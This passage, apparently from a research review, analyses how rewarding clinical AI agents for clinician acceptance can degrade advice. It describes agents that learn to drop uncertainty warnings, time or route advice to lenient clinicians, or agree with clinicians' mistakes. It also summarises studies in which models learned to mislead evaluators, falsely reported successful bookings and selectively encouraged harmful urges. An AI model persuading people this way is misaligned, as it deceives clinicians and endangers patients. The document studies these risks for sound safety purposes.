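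Under conditional trust, γ was 1 minus the model's latest false-positive rate. If the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors, the clinician followed it 80% of the time. Adam and colleagues considered this more realistic and cited experiments by Yin and colleagues in which people lost trust in a model after seeing it perform poorly. Conditional trust resembles the rule above in which caught errors lower d, and it limited the rise in false positives for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another.

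It didn't work for the random forest. Adam and colleagues calculated the clinician's trust from the model's false-positive rate on the original training data, since the later data contained altered labels. The forest's cut-off rose quickly as new data came in, which lowered its false-positive rate on the original patients. The simulated clinician therefore trusted the forest more as it got worse. The clinicians in the ten-round example judged reliability by the acceptance rate instead, but that measure also improved when the advice hadn't.

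### Detecting and removing the altered labels

Adam and colleagues also proposed a test for the loop. Developers check whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises after the hospital starts using it. The loop raises this share because an altered label always agrees with the model. A team that wasn't expecting a loop might well mistake the rise for an improvement.

How much the model degraded before the test detected the loop depended on the amount of original training data. In one run, an XGBoost model trained on only 100 patients began with a false-positive rate of 5%, which had risen to 25% when the test detected the loop after 40 new patients. With 1,000 training patients, the test needed 440 new patients to detect the loop, and the rate was still about 5%.

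They tried three ways of removing suspect patients before retraining, and compared each with an ideal method that removed exactly the patients whose labels they had altered:

- Removing every new patient for whom the model had predicted death worked best and came close to the ideal.
- Removing random patients labelled as deaths, just enough to bring the share of deaths back to its earlier level, worked nearly as well.
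- Removing the predicted deaths that the model was least confident about did worse than removing patients at random.

The last result is surprising because a model's least confident predictions should include more of its mistakes, provided its stated probabilities are accurate and the mix of patients stays the same. Adam and colleagues suspect that these conditions did not hold. They also found that removing predicted deaths improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so this method may have worked partly because of quirks in this hospital's data.

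This study simulates corrupted outcome labels and does not test an acceptance reward. Its models predicted deaths but made no recommendations for clinicians to accept. Adam and colleagues call it a worst-case analysis, which seems fair because the full-trust version assumes that every false alarm causes the patient's death.

An acceptance reward can go wrong more easily, because its label is misleading as soon as a clinician approves bad advice, even if the patient is not harmed. The most successful remedy, discarding the cases that the model could have influenced, would also be hard to apply. An agent trained on acceptance learns only from responses to its own advice, so it could have influenced every case.

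### Skill after months with AI

Clinicians who often defer might also get worse at checking because they practise it less, which researchers call deskilling. In the model, s would fall and w would rise. If w went from 0.2 to 0.4, clinicians would accept 40% of wrong advice even if they checked everything, and telling them to check more often wouldn't restore the lost skill.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

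*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

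With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%. Someone who compared only the later examinations would think the tool had raised detection by about three points, although that difference could easily be chance. Even with the tool, detection was about three points lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of these tools because doctors in the comparison group could already have come to rely on AI.

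A comment published with the study described it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). But patients examined at different times can differ in many ways. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

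Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69). They point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up. But the later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and younger patients have far fewer adenomas. The adjustment grouped patients only as under 60 or 60 and over, so it may have missed part of the age difference.

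Zhou (2025) reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* and considers differences between the patients a major concern. She adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the colonoscope, which can strongly affect how much they find. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or were just working faster.

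The results also don't quite fit a general loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per examination was almost exactly the same in both periods. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

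### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
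|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After losing it, neither group performed significantly differently from before they had used it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range includes a small decline but excludes one as large as in the Polish study (0.69), although the two studies counted different growths.

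Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary, which would point more to reduced attention than to lost skill. Doctors used to the AI's help may have been a little less attentive on days without it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, and so had no reliance to recover from, since their detection rate didn't improve when they had it.

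A longer Japanese study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients after matching the two groups. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, while those who had found few showed no significant change. However, doctors may also improve with practice over three years, which could hide a small loss from using AI.

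Detection rates may not capture everything that matters about a doctor's attention. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the tool may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group argues that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the AI to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. That explanation seems more likely, but only a randomised comparison could settle the question.

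In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as evidence from a single before-and-after study that cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian and Japanese results support that caution. All these studies also concern a visual task, and a doctor who becomes less alert to polyps may still be able to judge a drug recommendation.

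### Which links have been observed

Researchers have seen some signs that clinicians check less when AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less while they watched colonoscopies with AI than without it. But the loop depends on clinicians checking less as they get used to the agent, and there is very little evidence about that. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, recorded trust and acceptance over 21 written cases in a row, some with wrong advice. That is too short a series to show what happens after six months on a ward. Hospitals may eventually have better data. The University of California, San Francisco has a platform for monitoring AI over time that includes automation bias and deskilling among its measures,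 according to slides by Yazdany.

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that clinicians often fail to reject it. But they measured this over only a few cases and didn't test whether the same clinicians would override fewer errors a year later. The fall from 56% to 10% in the example is therefore an assumption about how behaviour changes and isn't based on clinical data.

Overrides led some recommendations to disappear from Singh and colleagues' live platform, which is some evidence from practice that clinicians' responses can make an agent's advice worse. But this is suppression bias, the opposite of a model absorbing its own errors because clinicians trusted them. Researchers have only simulated that second problem, and the model in Adam and colleagues' simulation learned from patient outcomes rather than clinician acceptance. None of the studies described here followed an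 agent whose acceptance rate rose while independent reviewers found that its accuracy stayed the same.

Researchers sometimes treat a rise in acceptance as good news. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists higher acceptance rates, fewer overrides and fewer second opinions among the positive changes in clinicians' behaviour. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new way of scoring the AI's confidence cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and presents this as a substantial improvement in agreement between the AI and clinicians. Clinicians overrode only 1.7% of the AI's most confident predictions. Those predictions may have deserved that trust, but clinicians would also have overridden few of them if they had stopped checking whenever they saw a high score.

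Other researchers reject that reading. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, warns that acceptance may reflect automation bias and that rejection may reflect good judgment. The ten-round example assumes that clinicians trust an agent more after seeing a high acceptance rate, but this is still untested. A hospital could test it fairly cheaply by showing the rate to some of its clinicians and hiding it from others.

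## How an agent can raise acceptance without better advice

In the ten-round example, acceptance rose because clinicians checked less. An agent can also raise acceptance by changing how it presents the same advice.

A recommendation consists of an action, r, and a presentation, which covers the wording, the evidence on the screen, the moment it appears and the person who sees it. If m stands for the presentation, the acceptance reward becomes

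J(π) = E[A(x, r, m)]

When training can adjust both the recommended action r and its presentation m, the agent can gain reward by improving the action or by making the presentation more persuasive. The policy gradient does not distinguish between the two. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training favors phrasings that clinicians accept more often.

With the SGLT2 inhibitor, for example, an agent could vary:

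- **Wording:** "Start the drug today" instead of "Consider starting the drug".
- **Stated confidence:** leaving out a remark that the kidney result is three months old and the advice may be wrong.
- **Evidence:** showing the 26% cut in hospital admissions but not the risk of ketoacidosis.
- **Defaults:** ticking the order in advance, so that declining takes more clicks than accepting.
- **Timing:** waiting until the end of a shift, when people catch fewer errors.
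- **Recipient:** sending the proposal to the clinician who accepts 95% of them instead of to the internist.

A language model that writes its own recommendations controls the first three, even if its developers didn't plan for it to. Whether it controls the rest depends on what its developers let it decide.

Timing can also change the advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared an AI that gave its opinion first with one that responded after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it went second. An agent that reads the clinician's plan before advising can earn acceptances by repeating it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-medical experiment, people were sceptical of advice that contradicted a judgment they had already made.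 If clinicians react similarly, an agent would get the most acceptances by advising after the clinician when it agrees with them and before the clinician when it disagrees.

### The same advice with and without warnings

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 1,700 are correct. One version of the agent adds "I'm unsure about this" to 400 of them, half of which are wrong. The other makes the same recommendations without the warnings. Clinicians check every recommendation that carries a warning and defer to the agent on half of the rest. As before, those who check accept 90% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. These numbers are illustrative.

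| | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 1,700) | 1,605 | 1,615 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 300) | 100 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 90% |

The version without warnings earns 90 more acceptances, and 80 of them are for wrong advice. An acceptance reward would therefore train the agent to drop its warnings, even though clinicians would want them. The difference in acceptance would exceed two standard errors after about 430 responses to each version. Two clinicians would produce that many in a week, by Singh and colleagues' estimate.

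Clinicians who later discovered errors the agent hadn't warned them about might trust it less. But if each response were rewarded separately, that loss of trust wouldn't lower the reward for the responses that left out the warnings.

### Training on evaluators' approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

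The researchers trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. Real people then judged the answers from before and after training:

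| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns correspond to P(accept | wrong) in the earlier model. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so reduced effort alone doesn't explain the results. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

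Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their length during training, which left the model without enough information to find the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't check whether the answers were correct, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

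Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with a newer model and let both it and the reward model see the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

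Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten inputs and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check long documents. The reply is a weak defence of the claim that ordinary training produces the effect, but it fairly describes some clinics. A clinician who approves a drafted order without opening the chart has about as much information as the reward model had. The failed replication suggests that approval can teach accuracy when the judge sees the evidence and the agent has the facts it needs, but hospitals can't assume that either condition holds.

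### Training on users' ratings

An agent that has information about the person judging it can adapt to that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

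In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about urges to do things such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement, even when they were only 2% of all users. The model identified them from clues in their background and still gave everyone else sensible advice.

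The 2% result is the closest evidence on choice of recipient, although the model selected only whom to mislead, not whom to talk to. A clinical agent could have similar information about its users, since Singh and colleagues propose storing each clinician's identity with every response. It could learn to mention uncertainty to the internist and omit it for the early-career clinician who accepts nearly everything. An average over all clinicians might hide this difference completely.

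Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from falsely confirming bookings to discouraging users from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change.

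No real person gave feedback in that study, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Later studies have mostly kept to simulations too:

- *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that when nearly 40% of the feedback came from biased simulated users, one model became substantially less honest. That threshold is far above 2%, but it concerns the model's overall honesty, not how it treats a small group.
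- *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in tasks that included sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception.
- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common, including paltering, which means misleading someone with carefully selected true statements. An agent that mentions only the benefits of a drug is doing the same thing.

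Different training can reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two releases of Meta's Llama that share a base model but had different later training. The newer one agreed sycophantically about a tenth as often. In a second pair of models, training on preferences made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. So feedback from people doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, because the effect depends on what the developers reward.

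### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish a test of the ratings alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift they caused.

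Before OpenAI launched the new version, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch. A hospital would be making the same mistake if it trained an agent on acceptance and then judged the new version by its acceptance rate. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

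### Models that agree with the doctor

An agent can easily get its advice accepted by agreeing with a clinician's mistake, and tests with medical prompts show that language models often agree with false claims. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models for advice based on a false premise, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. These are the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Three versions of GPT-4 still complied in all 50 cases. Llama3-70B refused more than any other model, in 21 of the 50 cases.

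These models are old now, and simple measures helped. With a prompt that allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on a separate set of cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, but the model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on medical exam questions. They added a wrong suggestion to each question, either as "I think the correct answer is" or with the claim that the user was a medical expert. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points with the plain suggestion and 19.8 with the expert one. GPT-OSS-120b's fell by 0.3 and 1.6. The results table lists drops of 1.9 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.2, but the text describes that model as resistant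 to the expert version, so its figures need some caution.

When Christophe and colleagues put the user's expertise in the background instructions instead of the question, the leading models were swayed much less. Some of the effect therefore depends on where the prompt mentions that expertise. Still, nearly every user of a clinical agent is a medical expert, and an agent that reads a clinician's notes will often see the clinician's opinion before giving its own.

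Neither study shows that training on approval caused the agreement. But if a model already tends to agree with experts, an acceptance reward would probably strengthen that tendency.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation is supposed to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

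Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 points above the baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the biased model's explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have used these explanations to reject the predictions, but most of the loss of accuracy evidently remained.

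This shows that explanations can fail to lower acceptance of wrong advice. Evidence that they raise acceptance is less consistent. In the study of intensive-care doctors described earlier, explanations made no further difference to prescriptions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

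Clinicians say they would trust advice more if it were explained. In a 2026 survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 64% of cardiologists reported high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, rising to 84% if the AI gave a rationale, though they hadn't seen any particular rationale. A convincing rationale can also be false. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 had fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references on an orthopaedics exam, including some cited for correct answers.

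Displayed confidence may have a stronger effect. The confidence score mentioned in the last section coincided with far fewer overrides, but it was meant to track accuracy, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of displaying confidence. A cleaner test would give people identical advice with different confidence scores. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes such an experiment, one of only three on confidence that it identified. A hospital could run the same comparison on written cases.

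The weak results for explanations also may not hold for an agent trained on acceptance. Researchers designed those explanations by hand to inform clinicians, then measured their average effect. An agent in training would try thousands of variations and keep the ones clinicians accepted, which could make its wrong advice as persuasive as the deliberately steered advice in the neurocritical-care preprint.

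### Would clinicians fall for it?

Clinicians have three advantages over the people in the language-model experiments: they know the subject, can examine the patient, and are answerable for mistakes. Wen and colleagues' question evaluators, by comparison, earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that users agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, and that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

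Many clinicians make the opposite error and reject correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists online. When the AI was right and their own first answer was wrong, they kept the wrong answer in 1,245 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in only 82 of 569. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

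More persuasive presentation would probably have helped those dermatologists, and training an agent on acceptance could produce it. The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much reward an agent could gain by getting more correct or more wrong recommendations accepted. If clinicians check everything, with q = 0.85, s = 0.9 and w = 0.2, getting every correct recommendation accepted would add 8.5 percentage points to the acceptance rate, and getting every wrong one accepted would add 12. But if s is only 0.3, as in the group where most clinicians doubted their ability to start the SGLT2 inhibitor, getting every correct recommendation accepted would add 59.5 points. A clear dosing plan and a list of follow-up tests might persuade many of those clinicians, which would benefit their patients and counter suppression bias.

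Correct advice should usually be easier to argue for, since the evidence supports it. The danger is greatest where clinicians already accept most good advice, because much of the remaining reward then comes from persuading them to accept bad advice. Less experienced clinicians may also be more vulnerable. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI that is confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon said "a junior doctor may not feel able to question" such an answer.

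None of these studies trained a clinical agent on acceptance, so the claim that one would learn to persuade clinicians to accept bad advice is still a prediction. Developers can make this less likely by letting training change only the recommended action, while people decide when advice appears, who receives it, what the defaults are and how uncertainty is shown. This separation is never complete with a language model, because the model still selects which facts to mention. Developers would also need to test before each release whether clinicians accept more of the agent's wrong advice than they did before.

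## What can be recovered from the logs alone

A developer who suspects that an acceptance reward is misleading may look first for a statistical correction, because the logs already exist and new experiments take time and money. Several corrections exist, but each needs an assumption that the developer can't confirm from clicks alone.

In this illustrative example, two services have the same acceptance rate. In the first, 95% of recommendations are correct, and clinicians check every recommendation. In the second, 80% are correct, and clinicians accept about 44% of all recommendations without checking. In both, clinicians who check accept 90% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones.

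| | Careful service | Trusting service |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Share of accepted advice that is wrong | 1% | 13% |
| Share of overridden advice that is wrong | 30% | 67% |
| Share of wrong advice that clinicians accept | 20% | 55% |

An acceptance reward would score the two agents equally. The acceptance rate is one number that depends on four unknowns (q, d, s and w), and more clicks would only make the estimate of it more precise.

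Expert review of a small random sample could tell the services apart. If reviewers judged accepted recommendations, the difference between 1% and 13% would exceed two standard errors after about 40 from each service. For overridden recommendations, about 13 from each would be enough. Overrides are riskier to rely on, though, because clinicians also override good advice when they are short of time or following a local protocol.

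If reviewers judged whether both accepted and overridden advice was correct, the developers could estimate how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Those two probabilities would be enough to judge the reward. The developers still couldn't tell whether clinicians accepted wrong advice out of deference or because they checked it poorly.

### Giving skilled clinicians more weight

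One correction is to count some clinicians' responses more than others'. Singh and colleagues give each clinician a skill score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weight her responses by

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is the weight of a clinician with no skill in that area and β₁ is the extra weight for full skill. They don't propose values for either.

The values of β₀ and β₁ can change which option the agent learns to recommend. In the SGLT2 inhibitor example, 70% of clinicians override the drug and have a skill score of about 0.2. Suppose the other 30% accept it and score 0.9. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, so acceptances make up 59% of the weighted responses and the agent keeps recommending the drug. If β₀ is 0.5 instead, the weights are 0.7 and 1.4, acceptances make up only 46%, and the agent still learns to prefer referral.

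The developers also have to find out who is skilled. Singh and colleagues would estimate skill and reward in alternation:

1. Hold the reward model fixed, and score each clinician by how well the model predicts her responses.
2. Hold the skill scores fixed, and refit the reward model with the new weights.
3. Repeat, so that each estimate improves the other.

A simplified example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a clinician's skill score is the probability the reward model gives to her choice. If all responses start with equal weight, the model gives referral a probability of 70%, so clinicians who refer score 0.7 and those who prescribe score 0.3. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, refitting raises the probability of referral to 82%, and another round raises it to 89%, so the internists, who were right to prescribe, end up with the lowest scores.

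Starting from the right scores may not help unless they keep some influence on later fits. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the first fit favours the drug by 59 to 41, but if 0.59 and 0.41 then replace those scores, the next fit favours referral by 63 to 37. Singh and colleagues would base the starting scores on credentials, experience and specialty, but they want the scores to change rapidly as data arrives, and would weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks. That looks risky when most clinicians lack the relevant skill. However, a real score would draw on many recommendations in the same area, so the internists could earn a high one from cases where the majority was right.

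Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and warn that the reward model could settle on any internally consistent answer, including one that reflects the clinicians' collective bias. To guard against this, they compare the finished model with patient outcomes not used to fit it. If the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about which clinicians are skilled. This check requires data beyond clicks, and it works only if the developers can establish which outcomes the actions caused.

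They also warn of "amplification bias". If the most skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, perhaps because they trained in the same region, giving them more weight makes the model learn that habit faster than equal weighting would. Nothing inside the system would reveal the mistake, so they recommend comparison with guidelines and other hospitals. Their method also needs clinicians to differ in skill, because otherwise it can't distinguish a bad recommendation from one that nobody feels able to carry out.

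Until outcomes arrive, weighting clinicians by apparent skill could also favour those who defer to the agent over those who use their own judgment. If the reward model ranks the agent's own recommendations highest, it will accurately predict the responses of a clinician who accepts 95% of them, and she will look highly skilled. A clinician who overrides a recommendation because her patient told her something that isn't in the chart will look unskilled, because the model can't predict her response.

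### Comparing clinicians with one another

Researchers who pay people to label text or images also have to work out whose answers to trust. A common method is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which gives each annotator a table of error rates and estimates those rates and the true answers together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation, which alternates between two steps. It uses the current error rates to find the probability of each possible true answer for every item, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error.

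Here, the item would be a recommendation for a particular patient, the true answer would be "correct" or "wrong", and the label would be an acceptance or an override. Suppose three clinicians respond independently to the same recommendation, and each accepts 90% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. If two accept and one overrides, the model multiplies the odds that the advice was correct by 4.5 for each acceptance and by 0.125 for the override, which raises the probability from 85% to 93%.

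The model is appealing because it can detect deference without a reference standard. If a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations whether or not her colleagues accept them, the model estimates that she accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, so it gives her responses no weight.

Hospital logs rarely show how different clinicians would respond to the same case, since usually only one clinician responds to a particular recommendation for a particular patient. Developers could pool similar patients, but the advice might be right for some of them and wrong for others. Comparisons can also mislead when there are few annotators per item. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that if a reliable annotator shares items with five others, and three of those are very unreliable, she will look unreliable too. A reliable internist who works mostly with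 colleagues who defer to the agent would look unreliable for the same reason.

The model also assumes that annotators are conditionally independent, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. This means that once we know the true answer, we can learn nothing more about one annotator's response from another's. The assumption can hold even if clinicians often defer, provided each does so at random. It fails when they have all seen the same advice and some of it is wrong but convincing, because a convincing mistake will mislead several of them at once.

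Suppose that 15% of recommendations are wrong, and that half of these look convincing. Clinicians accept 95% of correct advice, 90% of convincing wrong advice and 10% of obviously wrong advice (again, illustrative numbers). The recommendations then fall into two clear groups, 92.5% that almost everyone accepts and 7.5% that almost everyone rejects. A model that uses these responses to label each recommendation correct or wrong would probably label the whole larger group correct, including half of the mistakes, because the responses separate advice by how convincing it is. Adding more clinicians wouldn't help, because it would only make the same two groups clearer.

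A later model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is. This helps when people guess on hard cases, because their errors then differ, but it helps less when a persuasive recommendation leads them all to the same error.

Studies of annotation suggest that seeing advice affects labels, though not always by much. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) compared experts who saw a computer's suggested labels with experts who didn't. Those who saw suggestions tended to prefer the suggested labels. In one of the two subject areas they also agreed with one another more often, and in the other the preference continued after the suggestions stopped. But they were about as consistent as the other experts when they relabelled old texts, and the study concluded that the suggestions didn't considerably change their decisions. In *Investigating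 label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's errors, including 99 cases where it had classified irrelevant tweets as comments.

The independence assumption is more plausible if clinicians record a plan before they see any advice, as officers using AI Consult could. Those plans would be closer to separate opinions on the same patient. The plans could still reflect a habit most clinicians learned in training, and the model would then treat that habit as the correct answer.

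### Correcting for trust, as search engines do

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. People click on high-ranked results partly because they never look at the lower ones (position bias) and partly because they trust the ranking, even when the text on the screen suggests that a result is irrelevant (trust bias). *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes how Agarwal and colleagues modelled trust bias in 2019 by separating a result's real relevance from the relevance that users perceive at its position.

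If ρ is the probability that a result is relevant, the chance of a click at rank k is

P(click) = αₖρ + βₖ

where βₖ is the chance that a user clicks on an irrelevant result at that rank, and αₖ is the extra chance if the result is relevant. The older correction, for position bias alone, divides clicks by the chance that users looked at that rank. Division can't remove βₖ, which is there even when the result is useless. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* therefore subtracts βₖ before dividing by αₖ, and proves that this corrects for both biases if the model holds. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) notes that the same formula also covers results so far down the list that nobody can see them.

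The model of acceptance used throughout has exactly this form. For a given type of recommendation, with q as the chance that it is correct, the acceptance rate is

A = (1 − d)(s − w)q + d + (1 − d)w

so α is (1 − d)(s − w) and β is d + (1 − d)w. The corrected estimate of q is (A − β)/α. In the careful service, α is 0.7 and β is 0.2, which gives (0.865 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.95. In the trusting service, α is about 0.394 and β is 0.55, which gives 0.80. The correction recovers the right answer for both, but only because we already know d, s and w. A developer who applied the careful service's values to the trusting service would also get 0.95.

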